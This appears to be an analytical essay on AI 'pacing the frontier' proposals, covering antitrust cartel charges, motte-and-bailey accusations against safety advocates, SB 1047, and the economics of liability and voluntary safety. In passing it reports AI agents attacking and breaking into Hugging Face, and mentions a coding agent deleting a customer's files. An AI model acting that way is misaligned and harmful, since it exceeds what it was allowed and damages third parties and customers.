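Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made this complaint in a federal lawsuit in California on September 18. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, through the essay and the public replies to it, and that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies control its safety.

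The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Four executives who say in public that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything, and praising an essay does not commit them to a particular pace. Messages in which they agreed to limit training, or not to release a model before a certain date, would be much stronger evidence.

Cory Doctorow, a writer who criticizes large technology companies from the left, sees a financial motive. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he argues that the big AI companies lose more money with each generation of models. If so, an agreement to build fewer generations would rescue them. Anthropic, at least, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, but a profitable company can also benefit from spending less on competition. In his own essay, Amodei promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing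 commercial advantage". He may only mean that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones, but the wording helps the critics because a cartel member could make the same promise.

A slowdown also affects companies that have not joined it. If the leaders work at a fraction *r* of full speed while a follower who is *G* months behind keeps going at full speed, the follower catches up after

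*G* / (1 − *r*) months.

If the leaders halve their speed, a follower six months behind them catches up in a year. A slowdown that covers only the leaders therefore shrinks their lead unless someone holds the followers back, which is why the parts of the plan about China matter to the cartel charge. Amodei defends export controls as a way to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI before democracies do. The controls would also protect Anthropic from some of its cheapest competition, and a ban on distillation would do so even more directly. A startup might reasonably ask whether the same restrictions would later apply to it.

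### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Four features of an agreement would help an outsider judge it.

| Feature | Suggests a safety agreement | Suggests a cartel | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Outsiders check the danger and publish what they find | Members vouch for one another | Embedded evaluators, which he wants governments to require |
| Newcomers | Anyone who meets the safety standard may compete | Members keep newcomers out, or forbid them to catch up | Frontier developers in democracies join; export controls restrain China |
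| Prices and sales | Members discuss only hazards and tests | Members discuss prices, customers or launch plans | A waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" |
| Expiry | It ends on a set date or once safeguards catch up | It lasts as long as members profit from it | He hopes to gain a year or two |

Launch plans are the difficult case, because rivals can hardly agree on a pace without learning something about each other's schedules. An independent evaluator could reduce the problem by telling each developer separately whether its safeguards were good enough to continue. The developers would then follow the same standard without sharing their schedules.

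Safety standards can also exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted down a plastic rival that the steel makers called a fire hazard. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied to this conduct. Cooperation can delay safety measures too. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution control to delay installing the equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if members promised not to adopt a costly safeguard until every member was ready.

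### What the law already allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing regardless of any benefit, but they judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", asking whether it harms competition more than it helps. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argues that the central question is whether cooperation hurts consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A shared test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon need not do any of these, but a cap on how fast members improve their models deliberately suppresses innovation.

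In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts, quoted without names in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether an agreement to slow the rollout of AI needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety within existing law. Another wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the panel's answers are not a survey of the profession.

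One of the experts raised a 1978 Supreme Court case that would make a cap on speed hard to defend. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. Under this precedent, AI companies could not defend a slowdown by arguing that AI is too dangerous to compete over, but they could defend a joint test by arguing that it makes AI more reliable and so helps them sell it. The claim that safety enables progress is therefore more useful in an antitrust court than the claim that progress is dangerous.

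Companies can also ask federal antitrust agencies about a plan before carrying it out. The Justice Department issues business review letters saying whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and he describes several routes with different degrees of protection.

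The companies have some reason to be nervous, though. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that AI companies could break the law through "information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who filed the September lawsuit, can also sue for three times their losses, and a business review letter from Assefi's division would not stop them.

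Some senators were working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had at one stage secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would protect AI companies when they share information about threats. An exemption this narrow would help a developer warn its rivals about a new attack, but it would not let them agree on a limit to the pace of development.

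Most of the cooperation Amodei wants needs no antitrust waiver. Under current law, developers can admit evaluators, publish incident reports and write common tests, and can request a review letter if they are worried. A joint limit on the rate of progress would probably need a waiver, or a statute that imposes the limit on everyone. Sacks's charge is therefore strong only against the joint limit.

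### Who should set the pace?

Some critics who are not accelerationists also distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a "ruse", yet they propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They therefore think such talks are worthwhile and possible without an exemption. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout is harsher, objecting that AI companies announce that their products may cause mass destruction and then ask for a regulator of their own, an end to state AI laws and immunity from the laws against collusion.

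David Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but asks, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, why Amodei should be the one to decide. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also says that Amodei has only ever supported rules that give Anthropic an advantage. That last claim goes too far, since the changes Anthropic sought to SB 1047 also eased the burden on its rivals.

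Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more practical. Like Gyges, he thinks they lack the power of bank supervisors, and he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also argues that because Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Enron paid Andersen, while METR refuses money from AI companies. That weakens the comparison, but an evaluator can still hope for a job at one of those companies.

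Karpf and Sacks both doubt the companies' plan but draw opposite conclusions. Karpf wants government enforcement, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the commission could already do much more to hold the industry liable for harm. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a third answer, a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly could decide how much delay people would accept for how much safety. It would still need experts to measure the danger and governments to enforce its decision.

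### From an agreement to a law

The White House took a milder course when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord thus provides for checks on the companies but not for a slowdown. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

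In November Amodei turned to legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a federal law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic was taking first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable.

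This change answers much of the cartel charge. Companies can lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they do not object to AI companies asking the government for regulation. Congress could also set an end date and write different limits for smaller developers, while rivals negotiating among themselves would have little reason to do either. But a speed limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep companies in the order they held when it took effect, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently in front.

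## Is "safety helps progress" a moderate front for a demand to stop?

On September 4, 2026, eight days before Amodei published his plan for a slowdown, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, called for a slowdown too. They asked AI companies to negotiate a pace for frontier development, let outsiders verify it and keep to it until safety research caught up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), a release from Wiener's office. Two years earlier, Wiener had assured the industry that innovation and safety go together. To a suspicious accelerationist, it looks as if a slowdown was always the aim and the talk of helping progress was a cover.

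### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of maneuver after the motte-and-bailey castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). Such a castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by desirable land, the bailey, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. People lived in the bailey, retreated to the dank tower when attacked, and returned when the attackers gave up. For Shackel, the bailey is an exciting claim that people want to make but can't defend well, and the motte is a dull claim that nobody can easily refute. His targets were postmodernist writers who seemed to say that people construct reality, then explained under criticism that they meant only people's beliefs about reality. Scott Alexander, the blogger who denies that AI safety is a corporate plot, helped popularize the idea in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014),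 a post on Slate Star Codex.

In the AI version, the modest claim is that sensible safeguards help AI succeed, and the bold claim is that governments should halt frontier AI or require a license to develop it. Evidence for the modest claim does little to support the bold one. A permanent halt would contradict the modest claim, since AI can't succeed if nobody may build it. Licensing is a very different demand from a halt because an industry can continue under it, as commercial aviation does even though regulators certify each new type of airliner.

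Ben Landau-Taylor comes close to making the full charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He writes that the activists he criticizes want onerous regulations "in order to slow down AI research", and that most of them consider a forced halt "desirable but impractical to achieve". Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, complains in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that an anti-AI coalition "continues to maneuver to find arguments to slow down AI progress". Sacks has gone further, blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025).

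Landau-Taylor and Ng don't use Shackel's term, but Landau-Taylor describes the motive that the charge depends on. People who want a halt but think they can't get one have a reason to ask for something smaller. He also weakens the charge by saying that the movement has no agreed platform. He writes that some members support safety benchmarks while others denounce them for making dangerous work look safe.

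Some people inside the movement share his suspicion. In a 2023 forum post, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour wrote that too many people in AI safety had told them progress toward human-level AI should ideally stop. These people said they would advocate only what seemed feasible, in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even if nobody said anything false. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, voluntary frameworks under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models improve.

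This testimony carries some weight because Leahy and Alfour themselves want the halt they accuse others of secretly wanting. But they don't name the people who confided in them, and it helps their campaign if many others seem to agree in private. One commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, complains in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the sophisticated position in her circle is to worry about over-regulation. She thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. If the people around her secretly wanted a halt, they would have little reason to argue against her.

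### What would prove the charge

Shackel writes of "systematic vacillation", so the evidence should show a speaker making the bold claim, retreating to the modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold claim once the challenge has passed. A hidden wish for a stop is not enough. People who change their minds after new evidence and say so have not vacillated in this way, and neither have people who openly support a law they consider second best.

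Disagreement between different people doesn't normally count either. If Eliezer Yudkowsky demands a shutdown and Wiener proposes a disclosure law, each may mean what he says. But Shackel later pointed out on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that a motte-and-bailey *doctrine* is a set of beliefs, not a single bad argument. Critics can therefore accuse a group whose members share the doctrine, if some advance the bold claim while others give them cover by defending the modest one. The charge fits the AI safety movement only if its moderates accept the bold claim. Moderates who publicly argue against a halt are not giving cover to people who want one.

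Support for a modest law is weak evidence that someone secretly wants a halt. Suppose 20 out of 100 people who follow AI policy want a halt. All 20 support a disclosure law, and so do 60 of the other 80. A supporter of the law then has a 25% chance of wanting a halt, barely more than the 20% for the whole group.

### What safety groups ask for

The groups that want a halt make little effort to hide it. Leahy and Alfour named Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, as the clearest public advocates of stopping. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk, published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley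 where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips learned to spread the warning about extinction. An organization trying to hide its fears behind a moderate front would not recruit them for that.

Other advocates ask for much less. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

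| Who | Public demand | Could frontier development continue? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | An international halt to frontier AI | No |
| Signers of the October 2025 statement | A ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied | Yes, short of superintelligence |
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Yes |
| Amodei | Mandatory tests and a coordinated slowdown | Yes, more slowly |
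| Supporters of SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes |

These people also argue with each other in public. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (October 2026) attacked the idea that a careful AI company must stop work alone and raise the alarm, whatever its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead for safety research at the last moment. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replied that a company could pause, move its staff to safety work while waiting for others to follow, and resume if none did.

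Several insiders reverse the accelerationists' accusation, saying that moderate talk about safety is a cover for building AI *faster*. Buterin argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's backup plan amounts in practice to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, since both let the supposed good guys accelerate. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project has a similar worry about plans that let a company release a model once auditors accept its argument that the model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover expects companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". In a debate described in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the safety commentator Liron Shapira called Anthropic's mission hypocritical because its existence makes building AI seem acceptable.

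These disputes are hard to reconcile with a single shared doctrine. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht writes that the movement is used to changing its specific requests quickly and has no policy goal as ambitious as Brexit. This flexibility shows that the movement lacks a plan, though critics may take it as evidence of a hidden one.

Suspicion of the word "pause" is more justified. A 2023 open letter, quoted by the forum user williamkiely, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Alexander hopes a global pause would last decades. Yudkowsky has proposed waiting until biotechnology produces people intelligent enough to build AI safely. Landau-Taylor calculates that even on very optimistic assumptions this would take 50 years, with 25 to develop the technology and 25 for the children to grow up and begin their careers.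 He also quotes an admission that this plan is "not being emphasized very hard in current messaging".

Someone who campaigned for a "pause" while privately meaning half a century would mislead voters who imagined six months. Alexander doesn't do this, because he publishes the longer figure. Even so, anyone who asks for a pause should say how long it would last and what would end it.

### Different words for different audiences

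Some safety groups do adjust their language to their audience. According to Ben's Bites' summary of work by the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory used surveys to test messages by age, gender and politics, and found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. This is ordinary political marketing, since both phrases can introduce the same demand.

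Ng gives a more troubling example, a British group that tested ways to raise alarm about AI. It found that warnings of extinction largely failed, whereas job losses and harm to children moved people to act. A group that worried only about extinction but campaigned on child safety because it polls better would be hiding its reasons. It could do so while asking everyone for the same law, so this fault is different from the one Shackel described. Ng says he respects people who state a sincere fear of extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to those who promote whatever concern will sway the public at the time.

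A comment under Leahy and Alfour's post gives a better-documented example of one person softening his words. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence. Altman talked about jobs. When Gary Marcus, another witness, objected that Altman had still not named his worst fear, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world". But he also called for licensing the most capable models, which was a bold demand, so he was playing down the danger rather than hiding a bold demand behind a modest one.

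Amodei has given critics more evidence for this charge. In the essay where he called for a power to block releases, he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". That sounds as if he settled for what he could get, though he also says that the risks were then too unclear for stricter rules, and both may be true. But he announced the change and gave his reasons, and he has not gone back to asking only for disclosure in response to critics' objections. He still opposes a complete stop.

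Ng accuses big AI companies of warning about danger in order to block open-source competitors. Anthropic has responded that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison 2026). A private request to officials for such a ban would contradict that statement and provide the kind of evidence needed to support Ng's accusation.

### Was SB 1047 a light-touch bill?

SB 1047 is a good test because its author himself made the modest claim that safety helps progress. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that innovation and safety "complement one another". He warned that a catastrophe would damage trust in all AI products, as a single collision had damaged trust in the robotaxi company Cruise. He called the bill "light touch" and said he had rejected licensing, automatic liability for damage, and lawsuits by members of the public. Others disagreed,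 and Brookings noted that descriptions of the bill ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian".

The table compares the letter with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that legislators passed three months later.

| Subject | Wiener's letter, May 2024 | The bill as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No license or permission needed | No license, but a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
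| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models in their possession | The same, including training; operators of large computing clusters must also be able to cut off customers with enough computing power to train a covered model |
| Liability | Only the attorney general may sue, and penalties are usually "extremely modest" | The attorney general may seek damages, court orders, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's training cost, then 30% |
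| Oversight | No "command-and-control regulation" | Yearly outside audits, yearly compliance statements, incident reports within 72 hours, and a nine-member board |

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, as well as very expensive modifications of them. Critical harms were harms such as mass casualties from a weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The duties would therefore have fallen on very few companies, and Wiener was right that most startups would have had none.

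For the companies it covered, the bill was much stricter than SB 53, which has no shutdown duty and no ban on release. A first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have led to a penalty of $100 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. The larger penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The letter was least convincing on open-weight models. Wiener correctly made the important point that the shutdown duty ended once a developer released a model's weights. But the ban on release also covered copies, and a developer had to explain how it tested for later changes, including the removal of safeguards. A developer would have found it hard to justify releasing the weights of a model that became dangerous without its safeguards.

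Opponents of SB 1047 exaggerated too. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection of statements from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation as saying developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". Under the text that passed, anyone who used enough computing power and spent more than $10 million to retrain a covered model became the responsible developer. The original developer mainly had to take reasonable care, not guarantee that nobody would ever misuse the model.

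People who wanted a stronger bill thought the amendments, many of which Anthropic had requested, had ruined it. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus quotes a summary saying the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press published the complaint that "requirements became suggestions". But the final text still said developers "shall" take each precaution, and it let the attorney general seek penalties for an imminent threat to public safety, as well as court orders to stop violations.

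"Light touch" was therefore a fair way to compare the bill with the harsher rules Wiener had rejected, but a misleading description of what a covered developer would have to do. His claim in August that the bill would not "in any way impede innovation" (Fortune, 2024) was wrong, because a ban on releasing dangerous models impedes some innovation on purpose.

Even so, Wiener's conduct doesn't fit Shackel's pattern, because he did not demand a halt and then deny it. In his letter, he told developers about the shutdown duty and conceded that the attorney general could, in rare cases, stop a company from developing or releasing a model. He described the bill more favorably than it deserved, but anyone could check his description against the text. He publicly called for a slowdown two years later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

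Much of the argument over the label was about the size of the danger. One critic of the bill conceded in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that it would be "among the lightest touch ways" to respond if AI models were already too dangerous to release openly and companies released them anyway. He did not think this was the case in 2024. People who disagree about the risk will disagree about whether the same bill is a light touch.

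### The same test for accelerationists

Accelerationists also make a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that they oppose badly made rules. Critics of SB 1047, for example, called its requirements "technically infeasible". The bold claim is that the danger is imaginary, or that AI needs no rules of its own. The newsletter From the New World, for example, described the *AI 2027* scenarios as "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality".

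Different people often make these claims, and, like safety advocates, they should not be blamed for what others say. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw in a bill is not responsible for insults in someone else's newsletter.

A few people have made both kinds of claim. Adam Thierer wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) with Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley, which treats alarm about AI as the latest in a series of overreactions to new technology. He also accepts that some harms could justify strict controls, but one of his two tests for them is much harder to meet than the other. There is no sign that he switches between the tests when challenged, so he may just have stated his view carelessly, but anyone debating him should ask which test he means.

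Marc Andreessen is a stronger candidate for someone whose moderate public position may hide a more extreme one. His manifesto treats any deceleration of AI as a cause of death, yet he gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which says it supports light regulation under one national standard. If he believes the manifesto, he should object to a national law that slows AI just as much as to fifty state laws. He could answer that he would prefer no such law but supports a light national standard as the least bad option. That position is honest if he states it openly, and the same is true for a safety advocate who wants a halt but campaigns for disclosure.

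Sacks has also changed his emphasis. In October 2025, by Albergotti's account, he thought that predictions of AI destroying humanity had proved wrong. In September 2026, he warned AI companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face happened between those dates, and he is as entitled as Amodei to respond to it. But his objection to a "patchwork" of state laws sounds like a complaint about badly made rules, while his rejection of any approval process for AI goes much further. If Congress considered a single national law with the same disclosure duties as SB 53, the patchwork objection would not apply, and Sacks would have to support the law or give another reason for opposing it.

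## Will companies supply safety without being required to?

Accelerationists can argue that if safety helps AI companies succeed, nobody should need to force them to provide it. If safety is profitable, companies will provide it voluntarily, because a careless company would lose its customers to a careful one, and a law would add only paperwork. If companies will provide it only under threat of a fine, then customers evidently don't think it is worth what it costs, and the claim that safety drives progress is false. Unlike the charge of regulatory capture, this argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

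Sacks made a practical version of this argument in September 2026. In the same post in which he accused AI companies of wanting a cartel, he allowed that they might have business reasons to slow down and told them to go ahead. As Constantin reports, he argued that they are already disciplined by market pressure and by product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. On September 14 he told Bloomberg that making products safe is a company's basic duty, and that companies should not offer safety in exchange for legal favors. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a summary of the interview by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that he agreed with Lina Khan's warning that AI companies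 could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology.

Mark Zuckerberg made the market half of the case a day later, writing that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so AI companies have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position. Huang said companies should pause when they find a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

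The dilemma depends on an ambiguity in the word "pays". Suppose a safety measure costs *C*, benefits the company by *B* and benefits everyone else by *E*. The company will adopt it if *B* > *C*, but society gains whenever *B* + *E* > *C*. The measure is therefore worth having, yet unprofitable, when

*B* < *C* < *B* + *E*.

Economists call *E* an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If *E* is small, the dilemma is sound, and a law requiring more safety than customers will pay for is probably wasteful. But companies can refuse a measure that would greatly benefit the world when *E* is large.

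If innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, as Andreessen himself says, *E* may be very large. At that rate, a new safety method worth $5 billion to the world would earn its inventor $100 million. Andreessen could answer that people invent plenty of things for their 2%, but they have little commercial reason to invent anything that would cost more than their share to develop.

### When reputation is enough

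Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) why a seller might keep a promise that no court would enforce. A company with a good name can charge somewhat more than its costs. If it cheats and customers find out, it loses that premium on all its future sales. When the premium brings in *m* a year and the interest rate is *r*, the company does better to keep its promise as long as

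*m* / *r* > *g*,

where *g* is what it would save by cheating.

For example, suppose a developer earns an extra $1 billion a year because businesses trust its models. At an interest rate of 10%, that trust is worth $10 billion, so the developer would be foolish to risk it by skipping $2 billion of testing. Much of AI safety works this way. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files or a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the customer will probably notice, complain and try a competitor. Zuckerberg and Huang are right that companies will care about such faults without a law.

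But this deterrent works only if customers find out. If there is only a one in ten chance that they will learn about the skipped tests, the developer saves $2 billion by skipping them and can expect to lose $1 billion. The company must also be earning a premium that it could lose. If a price war eliminated that premium, it would also eliminate the company's reason to protect its reputation, which is a problem for accelerationists who count on fierce competition to make AI safe.

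### What buyers can't see

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can ruin a market. His example was used cars, whose sellers know much more about them than buyers do. The same could happen with AI. Suppose thorough testing adds $20 a year to the cost of serving a customer, and the customer would pay $30 for it. If customers can't recognize a well-tested model and think half the models on sale are well tested, they will pay only $15 extra for any of them. A careful company then loses $5 per customer by testing. It stops testing, customers learn to expect less, and they become willing to pay even less.

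In a case like this, a rule can make safety profitable. If an independent auditor shows customers which models are well tested, the careful company can charge up to $30 extra and make a profit. A safety measure may therefore have commercial value even if companies did not offer it before the law required disclosure.

Companies can also hire auditors without a law. Makers of electrical appliances, for example, have long paid Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and Anthropic invited METR into its offices. But this works only if customers trust the auditor, and Sacks doesn't trust METR. In the Bloomberg interview, he said that the United States should have some standards for transparency and audits, as long as the auditors have no cozy ties to the companies. This is a large concession that puts him fairly close to what Illinois has enacted, although he would presumably want one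 national rule.

Audits help customers choose, but they do less for people who aren't customers. Zuckerberg wrote about agents that are misaligned with their *users*, though someone planning a cyberattack also wants an agent that does what it is told. The incentive he describes could make a model more obedient to its owner without making it safer for the owner's victims. Hugging Face was a third party rather than a customer when models broke into it. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, sees the whole history of Big Tech over 25 years as one of "improperly accounted for externalities". He dislikes Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue.

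Lost trust can be an externality too, because according to the safety-as-enabler argument, a serious accident turns people against AI in general. Suppose an accident costs the industry $100 billion in lost sales, and the company at fault has a quarter of the market. If the losses follow market share, its rivals bear $75 billion. The company has a commercial reason to consider only its own $25 billion, so it will spend too little on prevention. Someone who thinks safety serves progress because accidents damage trust in the whole industry should therefore also expect companies to provide too little safety.

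If customers instead blame one brand and move to another, the market works much better. At a conference on September 15, Amodei said it was tempting to call a competitor unsafe after an accident, but more responsible for a company to look at its own record. His advice may be good for safety research, but in a market that rewarded careful companies, criticism from rivals would be one way for customers to learn which companies to avoid.

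### A company that can't pay

Legal liability is supposed to align a company's interest with everyone else's by making the company pay for the harm it does to third parties. Courts can order payment after a harm occurs, so they don't need to predict it. The research institute LawAI argues that liability can address third-party harms where market mechanisms fail, even though people disagree widely about how likely those harms are.

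The economist Steven Shavell described the main obstacle in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot pay more than it has, so it will partly ignore any harm beyond that amount. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages judgment-proof.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's model will cause $1 trillion in harm, and that spending $2 billion on safeguards would halve that chance. The expected harm falls by

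0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion,

so society comes out $3 billion ahead. But if the developer has $100 billion in assets, that is the most it can lose. The safeguards save it only

0.5% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion.

The company won't spend $2 billion to save $0.5 billion, even if the courts are certain to find it liable. With these figures, the safeguards are worth buying for society if the original chance of disaster is above 0.4%, but for the company only if that chance is above 4%. Between those two thresholds, a law-abiding board that thinks only about money will turn down safeguards that the public ought to want.

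An accelerationist can object that the leading developers have far more than $100 billion to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn. If a trillion-dollar disaster would wipe out all of that value, Anthropic's owners have reason to buy the safeguards once the chance of disaster passes about 0.41%, almost the same as the figure for society. This objection is good, and it also raises a problem for the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which exempt small developers from most duties even though liability deters those developers least.

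The objection is weaker if a company might escape a lawsuit. If victims have a one-in-four chance of tracing the harm and winning, Anthropic's owners break even at about 1.7%. They would also have no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion pandemic than a $1 trillion one, since they would lose everything in either case.

Finally, liability deters a company only from risks it believes are real. Sacks told reporters that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", as quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. An executive who agrees with him will put the chance of disaster close to zero and see no reason to buy safeguards, however well the courts work.

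### What companies did in 2026

The theory predicts that companies will usually supply safety their customers can see and will undersupply safety that mainly protects outsiders. The table sorts the main events by who stood to benefit.

| Event | Who mainly benefits from the safety | Likely pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Meta delays its agent, Muse | Customers | Reputation |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens | Customers | Parents and legal scrutiny |
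| Character.AI restricts minors | Customers | Lawsuits |
| OpenAI pauses training | Outsiders | A public attack on a known victim |
| OpenAI and Anthropic hold back models | Customers and outsiders | Staff concerns, liability and state law |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Outsiders, had it kept the promise | Competition |

Meta's delay fits the market account well, because an agent that people don't trust will not sell. Zuckerberg said that his company held back Muse over safety and security concerns, without asking its rivals to do the same, because the delay was right for people and for Meta. In August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls and reminders to take breaks. Parents can see these features, and OpenAI was already facing legal scrutiny over how its chatbot dealt with young people.

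Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions, is a much less encouraging case. Parents care deeply about their children's safety, but they couldn't see what a chatbot was telling a child in private. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and other families followed. The company stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Liability seems to have changed the company's behavior, but only after children had died.

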